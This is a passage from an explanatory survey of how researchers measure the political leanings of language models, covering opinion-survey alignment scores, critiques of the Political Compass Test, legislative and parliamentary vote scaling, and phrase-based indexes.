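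An orientation test places a model on a scale its designers drew. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with actual people instead. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, together with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people over 65. For each question they measured how far a model's spread of answers was from a group's:

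alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers, and the distance is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the list to turn one distribution into the other. The published score averages this over all questions.

An invented group shows how the measure behaves.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Alignment with the group |
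|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Model that always gives the group's commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Model that always says "a fair amount" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Model that answers at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |

The random model scores higher because its answers are spread out, like the group's. The spread of answers also affects the main result. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the company had tuned using human feedback, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people. The untuned base model ada scored 0.791 with very liberal people and 0.811 with very conservative ones, both higher than the tuned model's score with any ideological group. Santurkar and colleagues note that text-davinci-003 usually put over 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, when asked about President Biden's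 job performance, it chose approval more than 99% of the time, which no real group of Democrats does. Low alignment can therefore mean that a model's opinions differ from the group's or that its answers vary too little. Comparing a model's scores across groups is more useful for measuring political lean. In that comparison, the tuned OpenAI models were closer to liberals, while the base models were closest to moderates or conservatives.

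Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested one Anthropic model, and its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among survey respondents, 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose that answer.

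When the researchers asked the model how a Russian would answer, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, whereas about 31% of actual Russians did.

### Answers that change with the question

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) challenged this approach in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, ten of which had pushed the models to pick one of the four answers. The team then showed ten models each statement and the four options without insisting on a choice. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so only 76% of the time.

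Two of the researchers then read 100 of the replies that had not picked an option. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them, argued for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only six. Forcing a choice therefore hides that many of these models presented both sides by default.

Stronger pressure did not work consistently either. One prompt included a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose an answer. The GPT-4 models still rarely complied. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats.

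The wording of the request also changed the results. When the team asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one. When they asked it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Those two positions are farther apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same test. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

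The team also asked models to write about each statement, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in writing. For Mistral the figure was 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement, which suggests that both were more inclined to agree in the multiple-choice format. This tendency would look like a left-wing lean if agreement counted as left-wing on most of the statements. About two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic statements were from left to right, which is consistent with this explanation.

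These models are now old, but the gap between multiple-choice and written answers persists. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put the same questions to seven open-weight models in both formats. The two answers fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases, and the scores correlated at 0.58. Replacing one side's terms with the other's in a question reversed the model's position in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs, compared with 9.8% of written ones. A loaded premise, such as a mention of pressure on public services in a question about immigration, usually had more effect on written answers than on multiple-choice ones.

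Information about the user also affects a model's answers. On a five-point scale, answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. A standard questionnaire would miss this difference because it doesn't tell the model anything about the user.

The order of the options is another possible problem, since some models favour whichever answer has a particular letter. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence of this but did not test it. Researchers can control for it fairly easily. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options and got the same main results, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* presented every statement in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

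### Does the arrow spin?

Rozado replied that a "spinning arrow" would not keep pointing the same way across models, tests and repeated runs. Scores in his study typically varied by only about 8% between runs, even though he had placed randomly chosen instructions around the questions. On an average economic score of −3.69, that is about 0.3 points.

The two findings can be reconciled. Rozado drew a new instruction for every question, so the effects of the wordings partly cancelled out within each test. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for all 62 statements, so its effect accumulated. Their models also stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings. A questionnaire can therefore be a reasonable guide to a model's general direction even if it is a poor guide to its exact position or its view on a single issue. Rozado accepts that the objection to forced choice is stronger and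 recommends studying open-ended answers too.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test more modestly, as a consistent basis for comparing many models. It presents its results as positions on that test rather than as a full account of the models' political reasoning. This is sensible when every model gets identical wording, although the test can still give the wrong position for a model that is unusually sensitive to that wording.

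Another reply is to write better questions. The Political Compass Test was designed mainly for Western politics, and critics object that it lacks a theoretical basis. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) proposes a measure grounded in theory. Deriving the statements from a definition of left and right makes it clearer what the score is supposed to mean, but a model may still change its answer when the wording changes.

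### Models beside legislators, judges and voters

Political scientists usually infer positions from how often people vote the same way, as DW-NOMINATE does for Congress, rather than from weights chosen by a test's designer. Aldahoul and colleagues applied such methods to 31 models, asking them to vote on 495 bills as members of the House, decide 59 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions as voters.

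| Compared with | Where the models came out |
|---|---|
| Members of Congress, main party dimension | between the two parties |
| Members of Congress, civil rights dimension | typical model more liberal than 86% of Democrats |
| Supreme Court justices | mostly between the liberal and conservative blocs |
| Voters | mostly close to strong Democrats |

The study disputes the view that models' political lean is small and much the same on every issue. Its results sometimes surprise readers who expect a simple left-wing lean. Part of the contrast between the Congress and voter results may come from the tasks. Members of Congress mostly vote with their party, while a model with no party to follow will often break with both parties, which puts it in the middle.

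Aldahoul and colleagues tested their claim that models' strong views cancel out by coding each survey answer as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and calculating the variance of the answers. For answers coded this way,

variance = 1 − (average answer)²

so anyone who takes each side half the time gets the maximum of 1. Strong partisans averaged 0.6, which corresponds to taking their own side about 82% of the time. But the questions allowed only "support" or "oppose", so a person with mild views and a person with extreme ones could give identical answers. The variance adds no information beyond how evenly the answers split.

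The results by topic are better evidence. Mistral Nemo's answers were strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative on guns and policing. But the 46 questions covered eight topics, so each topic score is based on about six answers.

The same study offers some of the best evidence that the answers a model selects on a questionnaire predict which way its conversations move people's opinions. About 1,500 people answered policy questions, some of them after chatting with a model that had taken an extreme position on that topic in its survey answers. Those who chatted were 5 percentage points more likely to choose the model's position, even though most of their messages only asked for information.

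### Voting on real motions

Most questionnaires are designed for one country, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice website. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave it to language models and found that they sided with left-leaning parties, especially the larger models. Such tools usually have only 20 to 65 statements, chosen by experts.

Parliamentary records contain far more material than questionnaires. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, along with the votes of every major party. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the introductions often contain persuasive language. The model had to answer "for" or "against", with "abstain" as a third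 option in Spain.

The researchers turned votes into positions using partial least squares. Gentzkow and Shapiro had used the first step of this method to score newspapers. In this version, votes replace phrases, and experts' ratings of the parties replace the Bush vote. The fitted formula gives each model a position on an economic axis and a social one. When the researchers left out one party at a time and predicted its position from the others, votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings.

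In all three countries, the models' votes agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the far right. Small models' votes sometimes changed when the researchers reworded the instruction, but the overall pattern held.

The positions on the map are harder to interpret. On the Dutch social axis, the models scored about 5 to 6, near the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties they often agreed with scored 1 to 2. This doesn't fit the paper's description of the models as socially progressive. The formula may explain the mismatch, because it places a model near the average party if the model's votes follow no party's pattern. Many of the models were small and old, such as Llama 2 7B, so inconsistent voting is plausible.

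A model that tends to answer "for" could also appear to agree with a party. If a left-wing party supported 70% of motions and a right-wing one 40%, a model that approved every motion would agree with them 70% and 40% of the time. A party's votes also depend on whether it is in government, since governing parties often reject opposition motions that they might otherwise support, a problem that also affected Canadian phrase lists.

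A further experiment avoids these difficulties by keeping the motion the same and changing only the party named as its author, so the topic can't explain a change in support. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 52 when the prompt attributes them to Vox, Spain's far-right party, the index is −8%. Most models became less supportive when the prompt named a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries.

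The benchmark's main practical advantage is that a researcher can rebuild it wherever a parliament publishes its votes and experts have rated its parties. New motions also keep it up to date, and a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

### Left on one measure, neutral on the other

A parliamentary phrase index can use the same legislature, but it measures something different. The table compares the two approaches.

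| | Questionnaire | Phrase index |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | the position a model picks | the words a model uses |
| Realism | low, since users rarely ask a chatbot to tick a box | higher, since it can score ordinary answers |
| Cost | four runs of the Political Compass Test take 248 one-number answers | Rozado's comparison with Congress used 5,160 texts per model |
| Transparency | varies, and the Political Compass Test's weights are undisclosed | anyone can look up which phrases produced a score |
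| Other countries | needs a translated test or local motions | needs a new phrase list for each parliament and language |

A model can lean left on a questionnaire and score as neutral on a phrase index without contradiction, because the questionnaire makes it take a side while the index measures its wording when it doesn't have to. Suppose a model strongly disagrees in every run that the rich are too highly taxed. With the invented weights used earlier, that answer alone moves its economic score 0.75 points to the left. But when users ask about inheritance tax, it explains both parties' arguments and uses "death tax" and "estate tax" equally often. Its score on the two-phrase index is −0.05, which is practically zero.

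Conversely, a model might split its ticked answers evenly between left and right but write only "estate tax", which would give it the lowest possible phrase score, −1.41.
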